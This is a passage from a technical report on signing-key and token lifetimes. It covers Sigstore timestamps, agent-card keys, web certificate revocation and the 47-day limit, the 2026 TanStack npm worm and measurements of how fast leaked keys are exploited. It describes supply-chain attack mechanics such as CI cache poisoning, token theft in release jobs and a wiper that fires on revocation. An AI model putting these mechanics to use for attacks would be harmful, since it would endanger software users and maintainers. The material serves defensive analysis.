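A thief can sign only within the ten minutes, but a malicious file signed in that time will still pass Bob's checks in ten years. A stolen access token is harmless once it expires, whereas the signed file stays dangerous until someone finds and blocks it. Sigstore suggests that small organisations keep a list of such files. Distributing that list takes as much work as distributing any other revocation, but each entry blocks one file and leaves the signer's other releases alone.

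### Whose clock to trust

Bob no longer checks whether the certificate is currently valid, so he depends on the recorded signing time. In the version of Rekor that most signers use, that time comes from Rekor's own clock. According to Sigstore's *Timestamps*, nobody outside Rekor can verify that clock, and the time is not part of the tamper-evident log, so Rekor could change it without detection. An attacker who controlled Rekor could therefore make a signature look older than it is. To forge a signature from Alice, the attacker would also need one of her old private keys, which her program should have discarded.

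Sigstore's *It's ten o'clock, do you know where your private keys are?*, from August 2021, proposed adding the time from several outside servers to the log every hour or so, to show whether Rekor's clock had drifted. According to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, the newer version of Rekor returns no signed times, so the signing program gets a timestamp from a separate service. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes a tool that refuses to sign to the new log unless it has such a service. Without the timestamp, Bob could not check the signature after ten minutes.

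The new log has accepted signatures since October 2025. Sigstore planned to move everyone to it but has since decided to keep the old version as the public default for the foreseeable future. The move would break some older programs, and the switch to quantum-resistant cryptography will break programs too, so the project wants to minimize disruption for users. Users can still choose the new log.

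The verifier also has to check that the timestamp is genuine. GitLab's *CVE-2026-48816* (2026) describes a flaw in a JavaScript library that checks Sigstore signatures. Unlike Microsoft's verifiers, the library checked the certificate's dates, but with some signature files it compared them with a log time that nobody had signed, so an attacker who supplied the file could choose the time. The next version fixed the flaw.

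### What a thief would take instead

Sigstore's signers have long-lived accounts instead of long-lived keys. *Establishing Provenance Before Coding* (2024) describes the change as binding each temporary key to an account that an identity provider manages. A thief who takes over Alice's account can make new keys and get valid certificates for them until she notices and recovers the account, so exposure is D + R, as for a key without expiry. Sigstore recommends two-factor login but does not handle stolen accounts itself.

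An account is still easier to protect and recover than a key. Alice can change her password and end the thief's sessions in one place, and Bob doesn't have to do anything. If Alice had lost a GPG key, every user would have had to replace the public key they trusted.

An attacker who controls the identity provider can sign as any of its users, and one who controls Fulcio can sign as anyone. Like Microsoft's issuer, Fulcio has its own signing key, which lasts much longer than ten minutes. Verifiers learn which Fulcio and Rekor keys to trust from a list signed with root keys. Five people from different companies and universities hold these root keys. Sigstore recommends keeping such keys offline and requiring several holders to sign any change, for example three of five. If a thief takes Fulcio's key, the holders can withdraw it and record when it was compromised, so that signatures made before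 then still pass. If an attacker controls the root, Sigstore's operators cannot recover.

Bob's software rejects any certificate that is missing from Fulcio's log, so a forger has to publish the forged certificate there, whereas the thief in the Microsoft case could forge tokens in private.

Some critics think these services are unnecessary. Chang (2023), in *How to Use Sigstore without Sigstore*, called the design "solving a problem with a method which requires the solution as the input". The identity provider has already vouched for Alice, so she may not seem to need a second authority to do the same. The Sigstore project answers that publishing the provider's tokens instead could reveal private details, such as whether an account has two-factor login, and would lose the public record. One practitioner whom Kalu and colleagues interviewed shared the concern about Fulcio and was considering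 OpenPubkey, which doesn't use the extra authority.

### Someone has to watch the log

The log makes misuse detectable but does not prevent it. Sigsum (2022), another log design, describes the purpose of logging as protecting users from malicious signatures made in secret. Requiring a log entry therefore helps even when the signer has a long-lived key, because a thief who uses the key has to leave a public trace. This shortens the detection delay D only if someone checks the log. Fulcio does not search its log for suspicious certificates, and Sigstore leaves that to the people whose identities appear there.

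Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes work on rekor-monitor, a program that searches the log for a given identity and alerts its owner. Maintainers can run it as a scheduled GitHub job. If it ran hourly, it would detect a forged signature after 30 minutes on average, and someone would then have to read the alert. By comparison, the forged Microsoft tokens went unnoticed for 31 days. The program can also search past log entries after a theft, which Sigstore's *Using rekor-monitor to Scan Your Transparency Logs* says can help an owner work out when their account was compromised.

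The alert is useful only if the owner can recognise a signature they did not make. This is easy for a project with one release a month, but a project with ten a day would need to compare the log automatically with its own list of releases. An attacker who takes over the usual release process can leave an entry that looks normal, as happened at TanStack in 2026.

Few signers seem to do any monitoring. Kalu and colleagues interviewed 17 security practitioners, 13 of them at organisations that use Sigstore, and heard very little about it. Only one person mentioned the effort it takes. The researchers found many participants through personal contacts, some of whom had worked on Sigstore, and one of the paper's authors sat on Sigstore's steering committee in 2022. If people this close to the project rarely mention monitoring, it is probably even rarer among ordinary users.

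Some companies do not use Rekor, the public log, because it would show outsiders what they sign. Five of the six participants who raised concerns about Rekor mentioned privacy. Companies can run their own copy of Sigstore, but only two participants' organisations had done so, and others complained about poor instructions and the cost of the machines.

### When the service is down

A Sigstore signer can sign only when the identity provider, Fulcio and Rekor are all working, whereas someone with a private key on their own machine can sign at any time. Sigstore's *Previous incidents* (2024) reports that on 8 August 2024 a database fault stopped Fulcio from issuing certificates until an engineer fixed it by hand. Sigstore aims to keep its public log available 99.5 per cent of the time, which would allow about 44 hours of downtime a year.

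Bob depends less on these services if Alice stores the log's proof beside her release, as Sigstore recommends, because his software can then check the proof without contacting Rekor. This also spares him problems like the one later in August 2024, when searches for older entries were slow or failed for about 11 hours.

The public service limits the number of signatures even when it is working normally. Four of the interview participants had trouble with this limit, and one said the service could not meet their company's needs. Rekor v2 can handle more requests, but it processes them in batches, so each signature takes a few seconds. That delay hardly matters for a monthly release, but an agent that waited for the log after each of 200 actions would lose several minutes.

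### An orchestrator that keeps its key

Agents also publish signed descriptions of themselves so that other agents can find out what they do and how to call them. The A2A protocol, a standard for communication between agents, calls such a description an agent card. Bernstein, a program that starts and coordinates agents, signs its card with its own key. It stores that key on disk because, according to Bernstein's *Persistent agent-card keystore*, making a new key at every restart would break verifiers that had saved the old public key.

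Bernstein lets verifiers keep a copy of the key for an hour. If the orchestrator restarted at a random moment, a verifier would have the wrong key for 30 minutes on average, unless it fetched a new copy as soon as it saw an unfamiliar key. If the orchestrator restarted every half hour, some verifiers would have the wrong key much of the time. Bernstein could have required verifiers to fetch the key for every check, but then nobody could check a card while the orchestrator was offline.

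To rotate the key, Bernstein makes a new one and keeps publishing the old public key beside it for 24 hours, which gives verifiers plenty of time to update. After a suspected theft, the operator is supposed to rotate at once and then shorten the 24 hours by editing the recorded rotation date. Verifiers with a saved copy of the published keys may still trust the stolen key for up to an hour, so the revocation delay R is about an hour at most if every verifier follows the rules.

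Bernstein stores its signing key in a file that only the account running Bernstein can read. The file is not encrypted, because Bernstein's makers wanted a signed card to work without extra infrastructure. Rotation moves the old private key to an archive folder, where it stays until the operator deletes it. The owner no longer needs that key, but a thief who copied it within the 24 hours could still sign with it.

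Sigstore avoids the problem because Bob's software saves Alice's identity instead of her public key. It takes the public key from each new certificate, so she can change keys with every signature without breaking anything. Bernstein could work the same way on a cloud platform that gives each program an identity token. On a laptop, someone might have to log in at every restart. A stored key is a reasonable choice for a program that has to run anywhere, though the owner should expect to rotate it.

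*The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (2025) describes a public directory of agents that recommends Sigstore but does not require it. A publisher signs an agent's record, and anyone who looks it up can check the certificate, the publisher's identity and the log entry. The directory stores signatures separately from the record, so an auditor can add a signature without altering the record. Clients have to check the certificate's expiry date against the time of signing, because if they used the current time, they would reject every record signed more than ten minutes ago.

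### Which agent signatures must outlive the task

Most of an agent's signatures matter only briefly. When an agent signs a random value to log in, the service checks the signature within seconds, so a key that disappears with the agent is good enough. Other signatures must remain verifiable for longer.

| What is signed | When others check it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| A random value, to log in | Within seconds | The agent's current public key |
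| A request to a service | On arrival | The current public key |
| The agent's published description | Whenever someone looks up the agent | A recent signature, which the publisher can renew |
| A code change or software release | For as long as anyone uses the software | The signer's identity and a trusted time |
| A record of actions, approvals or payments | In an audit or dispute, perhaps years later | The signer's identity and a trusted time |

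A request moves to the last row if the service keeps it as evidence that the agent made it. The company then needs to save the certificate and a timestamp with the request, because the agent and its key will be gone by the time anyone disputes it. Bernstein's approach would not work here because it stops publishing an old key after 24 hours. That is fine for a card, which the orchestrator can sign again, but nobody could check last year's records unless someone had saved the public key.

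A long-lived key does not solve this by itself. In InterSAGE, the agent signs its record of actions with a key tied to its lasting identity. Without trusted timestamps, someone who stole that key could write a false history and backdate it. Neither the company nor anyone trying to hold it responsible could easily prove which version was real.

Putting every action in the public log would be impractical. If each of the 100,000 daily tasks in Artis's example included 200 signed actions, the company would add 20 million entries a day, more than three times what the whole log held in late 2022. The entries would also show publicly when its agents were working and under what identity. A more efficient method is to chain the record, so that each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, and to sign and timestamp only the last entry. No earlier entry can then be changed without detection.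 The timestamp service receives only a fingerprint, which doesn't reveal what the agent did.

An intruder in the agent's runtime could still rewrite the record before the agent signs it. If the agent signs only once, at the end of a three-hour task, the intruder could alter up to three hours of history. Signing and timestamping the record every minute would limit undetected changes to the last minute, because anyone who compared the record with the earlier timestamps would notice changes to older entries. The three-hour task would then need 180 timestamps, which the company would have to store somewhere the agent cannot delete them.

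## Web certificates: shorter lifetimes in place of revocation

A website has to prove its identity to every new visitor, so it can't discard its private key after ten minutes as a Sigstore signer does. Its server keeps the key and sends each visitor's browser a certificate, which a certificate authority issued after checking that the applicant controlled the site's name. A thief who copies the key can impersonate the site, but only by intercepting or redirecting a visitor's connection, for example by running the visitor's Wi-Fi network or tampering with the lookup that finds the site's address.

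The web certificate system has had both expiry and revocation since it began, and it is large enough for researchers to measure how well each works. Their results have helped persuade browser makers and certificate authorities to rely more on expiry.

### Revocation lists and online checks

When an owner reports a stolen key, the authority adds the certificate's serial number to a certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed file that also gives the time of each revocation and sometimes the reason. A browser can download the list and keep it for hours or days, but it will miss later revocations until it downloads the list again.

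With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the browser instead asks the authority about one certificate and gets a signed answer. *Private Key Leaks in the Wild* (Ferry, Valadon and colleagues, 2026) describes three weaknesses. The request travels unencrypted, so others on the network can read it. It delays the connection by 100 to 300 milliseconds. Browsers may reuse an answer for up to seven days, so an attacker can replay an old "good" answer after the authority has revoked the certificate.

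OCSP also lets the authority see which sites a visitor opens. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that issues free certificates, stopped offering the service partly for this reason and partly because of its cost (*OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, 2025). At its peak in 2025 the service handled about 340 billion requests a month, or roughly 130,000 a second.

When the authority's server doesn't answer, browsers that check for revocation usually let the connection proceed, a policy called soft-fail. Otherwise, one broken server could block every site that the authority had certified.

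Soft-fail makes the check easy for a thief to bypass. To use a stolen key, the thief must already control part of the visitor's connection, and can use that control to block the browser's request to the authority. The browser then gets no answer and accepts the revoked certificate. Netcraft's *Certificate revocation* made this point after the Heartbleed flaw of 2014. The check still works against a thief who can redirect visitors but can't block their other traffic.

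Stapling was meant to fix this by having the website's server fetch a recent OCSP answer and send it with the certificate, so the browser doesn't have to ask. A thief can leave the answer out unless the certificate carries a mark called Must-Staple, which makes the answer compulsory. Firefox enforced that mark, but few website owners requested it. Let's Encrypt stopped accepting requests for it in May 2025, three months before it shut down OCSP.

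Browser makers have also tried sending revocations to browsers in advance, so that a thief has no request to block. Chrome receives a short list called CRLSet. Adam Langley, who worked on it, wrote on his blog, ImperialViolet (2014), that soft-fail checking offered nothing and that CRLSet would be better than nothing. In 2015, researchers at Northeastern University found that CRLSet covered 0.35 per cent of all revocations. They also tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system and found that none of the mobile browsers ever checked whether a certificate had been revoked.

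Firefox now has a better system, CRLite. According to Ferry and colleagues, it compresses the revocations from nearly all authorities into about 300 kilobytes of downloads a day, with an update every 12 hours. A thief can't block the check because the browser makes it on the user's own computer. For Firefox users, R could fall to about a day, but only if the owner asks for the revocation.

### What owners did after Heartbleed

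Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, the software that many web servers used for HTTPS. An attacker could send a malformed message and read up to 64 kilobytes of a server's memory at a time, possibly including the private key, without leaving a trace in the server's logs. After the announcement on 7 April 2014, every owner of a vulnerable server had reason to repair the software, get a certificate for a new key and revoke the old certificate.

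Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues, in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, measured how many did so. They used 28 roughly weekly scans of the internet and kept the 628,692 valid certificates that belonged to the million most popular websites. Many owners had already repaired their servers, so the researchers identified the formerly vulnerable ones by an unusual combination of features. This method recognised 98 per cent of the servers that another team had confirmed as vulnerable.

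A study of the Heartbleed bug found 107,712 certificates whose keys an attacker could have taken. Three weeks after the bug was announced, owners had replaced only 27 per cent of them and revoked less than 13 per cent. Of the certificates that owners replaced because of Heartbleed, 60 per cent were still not revoked. About 4 per cent of the replacements used the same key as before, so any stolen copy of that key would still work.

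Revocations dropped every weekend, which suggests that the delay came from people having to act. The certificate authorities were not the main cause, since 95 per cent of them had signed a new revocation list within the previous 24 hours.

Heartbleed is a useful test because its announcement ended the detection delay D for everyone on the same day, leaving only R. For most owners, R had no clear end. A fifth of the certificates that owners had replaced but not revoked would stay valid for two years or more, and some until 2020. If certificates had been limited to 90 days, the last exposed one would have expired by 6 July 2014, or by 24 May with a 47-day limit.

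Expiry would have helped only if owners also changed their keys, but before Heartbleed up to 53 per cent of replacement certificates kept the old key.

Owners are still slow to revoke certificates. Ferry and colleagues at GitGuardian and Google took 945,560 private keys that people had published by mistake, mostly in code on GitHub, and looked for matching certificates in the public logs where authorities record what they issue. In September 2025, 2,622 of the keys still had a valid certificate. The researchers found only 80 revocations. A fifth of the keys leaked on GitHub had been public for at least two years. One leaked key had 4,614 certificates over three years.

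They then sent more than 4,300 emails to owners, got 54 replies, and asked the authorities to revoke 2,193 certificates. By January 2026, 58 per cent of the 2,622 certificates had expired and 18.5 per cent showed as revoked. The researchers' tool checks the expiry date first, so some of the certificates counted as expired may also have been revoked. Even after this campaign, expiry had apparently ended more of the certificates than revocation had.

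CRLite doesn't solve this problem. It makes browsers act on a revocation, but most of the owners in both studies never requested one.

### Certificates in the wrong hands

A key can end up in the wrong hands without being stolen. Someone who sells a domain name may keep a valid certificate for it. A company that hires a content delivery network to serve copies of its website from many locations often lets the network hold the private key, and the network still has that key after the company leaves.

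In *Stale TLS Certificates* (2023), Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues compared 5 billion certificates from the public logs with revocation lists, registration records for .com and .net domains, and daily scans showing which sites had stopped using Cloudflare. They looked for certificates whose private keys were held by someone other than the domain's current owner. On an average day, they found another 347 affected domains through reported key compromise, 1,214 through a change of owner and 7,722 through a departure from Cloudflare.

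They then recalculated every stale period as if certificates had a shorter maximum lifetime. The table gives the share of stale days that each limit would have removed.

| Maximum lifetime | Key compromise | New domain owner | Left Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 215 days | 44% | 36% | 45% |
| 90 days | 75% | 87% | 75% |
| 45 days | 90% | 97% | 98% |

According to the paper's summary, a 90-day limit would cut stale time by 75 per cent. The introduction gives a range of 29 to 67 per cent, which doesn't match the detailed results.

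Only 1 per cent of the reported key compromises came more than 90 days after the certificate was issued. A 90-day limit would therefore have prevented almost none of them, and nearly all its benefit would come from ending compromises sooner. The stolen keys were usually almost new, whereas the earlier assumption was that theft happens at a random moment in a key's life. More than 65 per cent of the reports came from one breach at the hosting company GoDaddy, so the pattern may not hold for other thefts.

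The estimates are also optimistic because they assume that nobody renews a stale certificate after it expires. An automatic system may keep renewing a certificate until the day a domain changes hands. Some authorities could also issue a new certificate without rechecking who controlled the domain, because they were allowed to rely on a check up to 398 days old.

Someone other than the domain's owner could use the keys for most of these certificates, whereas Artis's 21,667 hours counted tokens that nobody had stolen. Ma and colleagues had no data on whether anyone had done so, and Cloudflare has no obvious reason to impersonate its former customers. In a sample of 100,000 domains that had changed owner, about 1 per cent had malicious activity that coincided with control of a stale certificate.

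### The cut to 47 days

Ma and colleagues presented the study in October 2024 to the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on the rules for public certificates. Six months later the Forum voted to cut the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 47. According to the Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), 25 issuers voted in favour, none against, and five abstained. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla also voted in favour.

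The Forum argued that a certificate describes the facts on the day of issue, and that this description becomes less reliable with time. It called revocation alone "untenable", because revocation needs several parties to act, while every browser already enforces expiry dates. It also wanted owners to be able to replace certificates quickly if someone found a weakness in the cryptography.

*SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025) gives the schedule for shortening certificate lifetimes. The maximum lifetime fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026 and will fall to 100 days on 15 March 2027 and 47 days on 15 March 2029. By then, authorities will also have to recheck control of a domain after ten days instead of 398, which will close most of the gap that Ma and colleagues left out of their estimates.

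Let's Encrypt will shorten its certificate lifetimes earlier. Its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* says that most of its certificates still last 90 days but will last 45 by February 2028. Dotcom-Monitor's *Let's Encrypt 45-Day Certificate Expiration* lists an intermediate step to 64 days in February 2027.

Certificate owners can already choose a much shorter lifetime. *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* (McPherrin, 2026) announced Let's Encrypt certificates that last 160 hours, just over six and a half days. Let's Encrypt has no plans to make them the default, because many owners have not automated renewal. According to Helme's *Blink and you'll miss them*, Google's certificate authority also offers six-day certificates.

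Under the Forum's rules, a certificate counts as short-lived if it lasts at most ten days, a limit that the Forum set to fall to seven. *We Issued Our First Six Day Cert*, a post on Let's Encrypt's forum, explains that these certificates need not include the address of any revocation service, and Let's Encrypt (2025) decided to leave the addresses out. An owner who notices a theft after an hour can get a new certificate at once but can't make browsers refuse the old one, so the thief may have another six days to use the stolen key. With a 90-day certificate the owner can request a revocation, but most browsers would probably ignore it.

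### What more frequent renewal costs

An owner has to renew a certificate before it expires, leaving time to fix any problems. Certbot, a program that automates renewal, renews a certificate when a third of its lifetime is left, or half if the lifetime is under ten days, according to Slashdot's *The EFF's 'Certbot' Now Supports Six-Day Certs*. The table applies that rule to each lifetime. Its last column assumes that every renewal makes a new key and that a thief copies the current key at a random moment.

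| Lifetime | Renewals a year | Time to fix a failed renewal | Average life left on a stolen key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 398 days | 1.4 | 133 days | 265 days |
| 200 days | 2.7 | 67 days | 133 days |
| 100 days | 5.5 | 33 days | 67 days |
| 47 days | 11.6 | 16 days | 31 days |
| 160 hours | 110 | 80 hours | 5 days |

A stolen key has two-thirds of its life left on average, or three-quarters for the shortest-lived certificates, not the half given in the opening section's table. The owner stops using each key well before it expires, as a safety margin, so a thief never gets one that is about to run out.

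The network company Akamai says that moving from annual to 47-day certificates multiplies the work by nine, which fits the table. If a renewal takes half an hour by hand, a company with 1,000 certificates would spend about 500 hours a year renewing them annually and about 5,800 hours under the 47-day limit, which is full-time work for three people. The Forum expects the shorter limit to encourage automation.

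Automated renewal can also fail. When Let's Encrypt halted issuance on 8 May 2026, sites with valid certificates kept working but every renewal in progress failed, according to mySites.guru (2026). An outage of a few hours rarely matters to a site that renews with 30 days to spare. A site with six-day certificates has only 80 hours to spare, so if its renewal first failed at 6 p.m. on a Friday, its certificate would expire at 2 a.m. on Tuesday. Over a holiday weekend, the staff might not notice until visitors saw warnings.

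Shorter lifetimes also mean more work for issuers. AppViewX's *Let's Encrypt Issued Its First Six-Day Certificate* reports that Let's Encrypt planned to be able to issue 100 million certificates a day. If an authority had an assumed 500 million certificates in use and owners followed Certbot's renewal rule, it would issue about 8 million a day with 90-day lifetimes, 17 million with 45-day lifetimes and 150 million with 160-hour lifetimes. The last figure is more than Let's Encrypt planned for.

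The public logs must store each of these certificates too. Ferry and colleagues report that the logs received more than 5 billion entries between January 2025 and early 2026, and that growing numbers of certificates and shorter lifetimes had made the original log design too expensive to keep running. Log operators are moving to a cheaper design. Shorter lifetimes also save some work, because an authority that issues only six-day certificates doesn't need to run a revocation service.

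### A safe key that certifies an exposed one

Delegated credentials, defined in the 2023 internet standard RFC 9345, let a website frequently change the key on its servers without asking the authority for more certificates.

1. The owner gets a certificate that permits delegation and keeps its private key on a well-protected machine.
2. Each exposed server makes its own key pair.
3. The protected machine signs a short statement containing the server's public key and an expiry time at most seven days away.
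4. The server sends visitors the certificate and the statement, and proves that it holds the short-lived private key.
5. The browser checks the authority's signature on the certificate, the certificate key's signature on the statement, and both expiry dates.

A thief who breaks into an exposed server can use its key for seven days at most, even if the certificate lasts 47 days. The owner could reduce that limit to one day and sign a new statement every few hours, without adding work for the authority or entries to the public logs. During an outage at the authority, the servers could keep changing keys until the certificate expired.

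Delegated credentials would suit companies that use content delivery networks. Ma and colleagues found that when customers left Cloudflare, the median stale certificate had 300 days left before it expired. If customers kept the certificate key and gave the network only delegated credentials, that time would fall to a week or less.

The method works only with browsers that support it, so servers need another arrangement for the rest. The protected machine could sign for each connection, for example, but this adds a delay. The statement has no field for narrowing permissions, so a delegated key can be used for every name in the certificate. An intruder who can make the protected machine sign new statements keeps access for as long as they can do so, in the same way as an intruder in an agent's runtime.

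The Rust library described earlier has much the same structure. For agents, though, the statement should also limit what the key can do.

### Where agents differ from websites

A website keeps one identity for years, while the company in Artis's example creates 100,000 agent identities a day. If each agent got a public web certificate, a thousand such companies would use all the daily capacity that Let's Encrypt planned. A company that gives each agent its own certificate will therefore probably run its own issuer, which can also set shorter lifetimes than the public authorities offer.

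Even the shortest-lived public certificates last far too long for most agents. A 160-hour certificate lasts 4,800 times as long as a two-minute task. Website owners accept lifetimes of days because their servers run continuously and need time to recover from a failed renewal. An agent that finishes in two minutes never has to renew its credential, and if it can't get one, its task can start later.

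A stolen agent token is also easier to use than a website's stolen key. A thief with the website's key has to intercept visitors one network at a time, but a thief with the token can usually call the service from anywhere.

Agents may be better placed than browsers to use revocation. Browser makers chose soft-fail, which accepts a certificate when its status can't be checked, because a strict check would have let one authority's outage block sites for millions of people. If a company runs both the issuer and the services its agents use, an outage stops only its own agents. The company can have a payment service refuse any token it can't check, though it may still want to let agents read a calendar during an outage. Even a strict check will accept a revoked token until the issuer updates its records, and researchers have measured revocation delays at cloud providers.

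Agents also rely on other companies' certificates when they connect to those companies' services over HTTPS. Ma and colleagues note that the software libraries that programs use for these connections generally don't check revocation by default. An agent could therefore send its token to an impostor that holds a service's stolen key, even after the service has revoked the certificate. The agent's owner can turn on checking where the library allows it, but otherwise has to wait for the certificate to expire.

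## The short-lived token stolen from TanStack, 2026

On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 software packages from TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries. One of the packages, react-router, has more than 12 million downloads a week. TanStack's release job used a token that existed only while the job ran. Malicious code inside the job used that access within minutes, so the attacker did not need a stored publishing key.

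TanStack publishes its npm packages through trusted publishing, in which a project tells npm which of its GitHub workflows may publish its packages. When that workflow runs, GitHub gives the job a signed identity token that names the repository, the workflow and the branch. npm checks the token and lets the job publish for a short time.

According to Endor Labs, a software security company, TanStack had adopted this method in place of long-lived tokens and required two-factor login for every maintainer. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* says there was no long-lived publishing token to steal. That is true of the release job, but TanStack's *Postmortem*, by the maintainer Tanner Linsley, claims only that nobody stole an npm token. It also notes that seven maintainers could publish the packages, and that each was a target for theft.

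### How malicious code reached the release job

An outsider proposed a change to TanStack's code, and a workflow that measures the code's size automatically ran the proposed version, much as a faulty workflow had at Trivy. The workflow's author had tried to limit such code to read-only access, but the limit did not cover the cache, a store of downloaded components that jobs reuse to save time. The outsider's code left altered files in the cache, and the release job later loaded them.

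| Time on 11 May (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:29 | The altered files enter the cache |
| 11:31 | The attacker empties and closes the proposal |
| 19:15:44 | A maintainer's unrelated fix starts a release job |
| 19:16:22 | Another fix starts a second release job |
| 19:20:39 | The first malicious versions reach npm |
| 19:20:47 | The first job ends |
| 19:26:14 | The second set of malicious versions reaches npm |
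| 19:26:20 | The second job ends |
| About 19:50 | An outside researcher reports the attack |
| About 20:30 | TanStack asks npm to remove the files |
| About 21:00 | TanStack confirms all 84 versions and starts marking them as deprecated |
| 21:30 | TanStack finds the cause and empties its caches |

Both release jobs failed because the altered files broke TanStack's tests, so each job skipped its own publishing step. But the malicious code was already running. It obtained each job's identity token and sent its packages directly to npm a few seconds before the job ended.

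### Why the packages looked genuine

npm had to decide whether the token came from TanStack's release workflow on the main branch, and it did. GitHub (2026) confirmed in its advisory that the attacker had published through the legitimate link between the workflow and npm, without modifying the workflow.

The packages also carried valid provenance, a signed statement of which pipeline built them. StepSecurity, a company that monitors such pipelines, told Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* that provenance identifies the pipeline but does not show "whether the pipeline was behaving as intended". One of its researchers called this the first documented npm worm (malicious software that spreads by itself) to produce packages with valid provenance, according to The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages*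 (2026). In August, attackers also published ten malicious versions of another package, all with valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026).

GitHub had issued these tokens itself, so checking them against the issuer's records would not have helped, though the same check could have exposed the forged Microsoft tokens. Unusually, the packages came from a job that had failed. Linsley suggests checking which workflow step a publication came from. TanStack could also have compared npm's list of new versions with its own list of successful releases, but it had no alerts on its publications.

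### Detection, clean-up and spread

The public report came about 24 minutes after the last malicious version was published. IT-Administrator's *Hunderte npm- und PyPI-Pakete mit Malware infiziert* reports that an automated scanner run by the security company Socket flagged each version within six minutes of publication.

Removing the packages took longer than finding them. npm doesn't let owners delete a version that other packages depend on, so TanStack had to ask npm's security staff to remove them. OpenNET's *В 42 NPM-пакета TanStack интегрирован самораспространяющийся червь* says the versions were blocked after an hour and a half, while Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack* says npm removed the files later that evening. Either way, people could install the packages long after the jobs that published them had ended.

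The malicious code searched for cloud credentials, GitHub and npm tokens, and private login keys on each computer that installed it. If it found a way to publish the victim's packages, it added itself to those too. The worm spread to packages from UiPath, Mistral AI, OpenSearch, Guardrails AI and others.

Sources differ on how many packages and versions were affected. In *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)*, NewMaxx (2026) gives at least 169 packages and 373 versions as of 12 May and warns that the numbers depend on the tracker. Endor Labs counted more than 160 malicious versions, devtake gives 404 versions, and OpenNET gives more than 400 packages. Some of these counts are later than others, and OpenNET may have mistaken a count of versions for a count of packages.

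The worm also made it dangerous to revoke the stolen token. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it left a program on developers' machines that checked a stolen GitHub token every 60 seconds and could try to erase the user's files if the token stopped working. The program shut itself down after 24 hours. An owner who followed the usual advice and revoked the token before cleaning the machine risked losing the files on it.

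### What the short lifetime achieved

The thief could get tokens only while a release job was running, and the two jobs lasted about five and ten minutes. Afterwards TanStack had no publishing token to find and replace, whereas at Trivy the attackers still had access 23 days after the first theft.

The attacker kept access through the altered cache. Any release job that loaded it before 21:30 would have run the malicious code and supplied another token, so the access lasted up to ten hours, until the cache was emptied. An intruder who stays in an agent's runtime can likewise keep getting new tokens.

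With a stolen long-lived token, the attacker could have published from any computer without waiting for a maintainer to start a release, and could have published again after the clean-up until TanStack identified and revoked the token. A maintainer's token might also have covered many more packages. TanStack has 295 on npm, and the release job apparently had the right to publish only the 42 that the attacker changed.

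The long-lived token would have been worse for the attacker in one respect. Packages published from the attacker's own computer would have lacked provenance from TanStack's pipeline, so users who required that provenance would have rejected them.

None of this reduced the harm from the first 84 versions. The malicious code needed only a few seconds to publish each set, so a one-minute token would have worked as well as a one-hour token. The versions then spread through other people's automatic installations. At the software company Grafana Labs, the malicious code ran at 19:21, within a minute of the first publication.

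### The credential that Grafana Labs missed

Grafana Labs replaced the credentials that the code could have taken, but missed one. According to the company's *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), an attacker first used that credential at 07:21 on 14 May, exactly 60 hours after the theft, and then copied all of the company's code repositories. A ransom demand followed on 15 May. Grafana Labs learned of it the next morning, did not pay, and had suspended the known stolen credentials by 19:33 that evening, five days after the theft.

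If the missed credential had lasted a day or less, it would have expired before the attacker tried it, even though nobody knew it was missing from the list. Grafana Labs reached the same view. It froze non-critical code changes on 18 May and began lifting the freeze on 26 May, but each repository first had to switch to a service that issues short-lived, narrowly limited credentials. Staff also scanned 1,200 repositories for tampering, and Mandiant's independent investigation found no tampering.

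The worm also got onto two employees' devices at OpenAI. According to VPN Central's *OpenAI says two employee devices were hit*, the repositories it reached held material for signing OpenAI's products. OpenAI found no misuse but replaced its certificates. In *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (13 May 2026), OpenAI told users of its Mac applications to update by 12 June. It also worked with platform providers to block new notarizations, the checks software must pass before a computer will readily run it, for anything signed with the old material. This let OpenAI block a thief's new programs centrally while users had a month to update, and Aqua had no equivalent for its GPG key.

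### How quickly attackers use a leaked key

Researchers have planted working AWS keys where thieves will find them, logged every use, and found that attackers' speed depends heavily on where the key is. Clutch Security, a company that sells credential protection, left keys on code repositories, package registries and forums. Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024) reports that attackers used the keys on GitHub and Docker Hub within minutes, and those on Pastebin and the Python package registry within hours. They took one to five days to use keys on sites such as GitLab, Reddit and Stack Overflow. Nobody used the keys on npm or in private GitHub notes.

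Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) describes a more controlled test. The company put one key in each of 75 private GitHub repositories, then made 15 repositories public for each of five periods, from 60 seconds to 12 hours. The first outside use came after six minutes, and most first visits came after about eight. Outsiders never reached the keys that were public for 60 seconds. They used between 32 and 42 of the other 60, a range given because the published counts by visitor may overlap.

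Of the 139 outside uses, 126 came from one operation that only checked whether the keys worked. Of all 139, 38 came after the repository was private again. Only one visitor looked at what the account contained. Codatus is building a service to warn about such changes to repositories, so it has an interest in the result, but the design is clear enough for others to repeat.

A thief with direct access to a server acts faster. CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (May 2026) reported on decoy keys left for five days on a server set up to look like AI infrastructure. In six cases, somebody used a key roughly 30 to 105 seconds after a thief read it, and in a seventh the gap was 37 minutes. Sometimes a different machine on another network used the key, so the thieves had already passed it on automatically. Uses continued for at least 17 hours after the researchers shut the server down. There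 were only seven cases, and the times exclude how long the thieves took to find the server.

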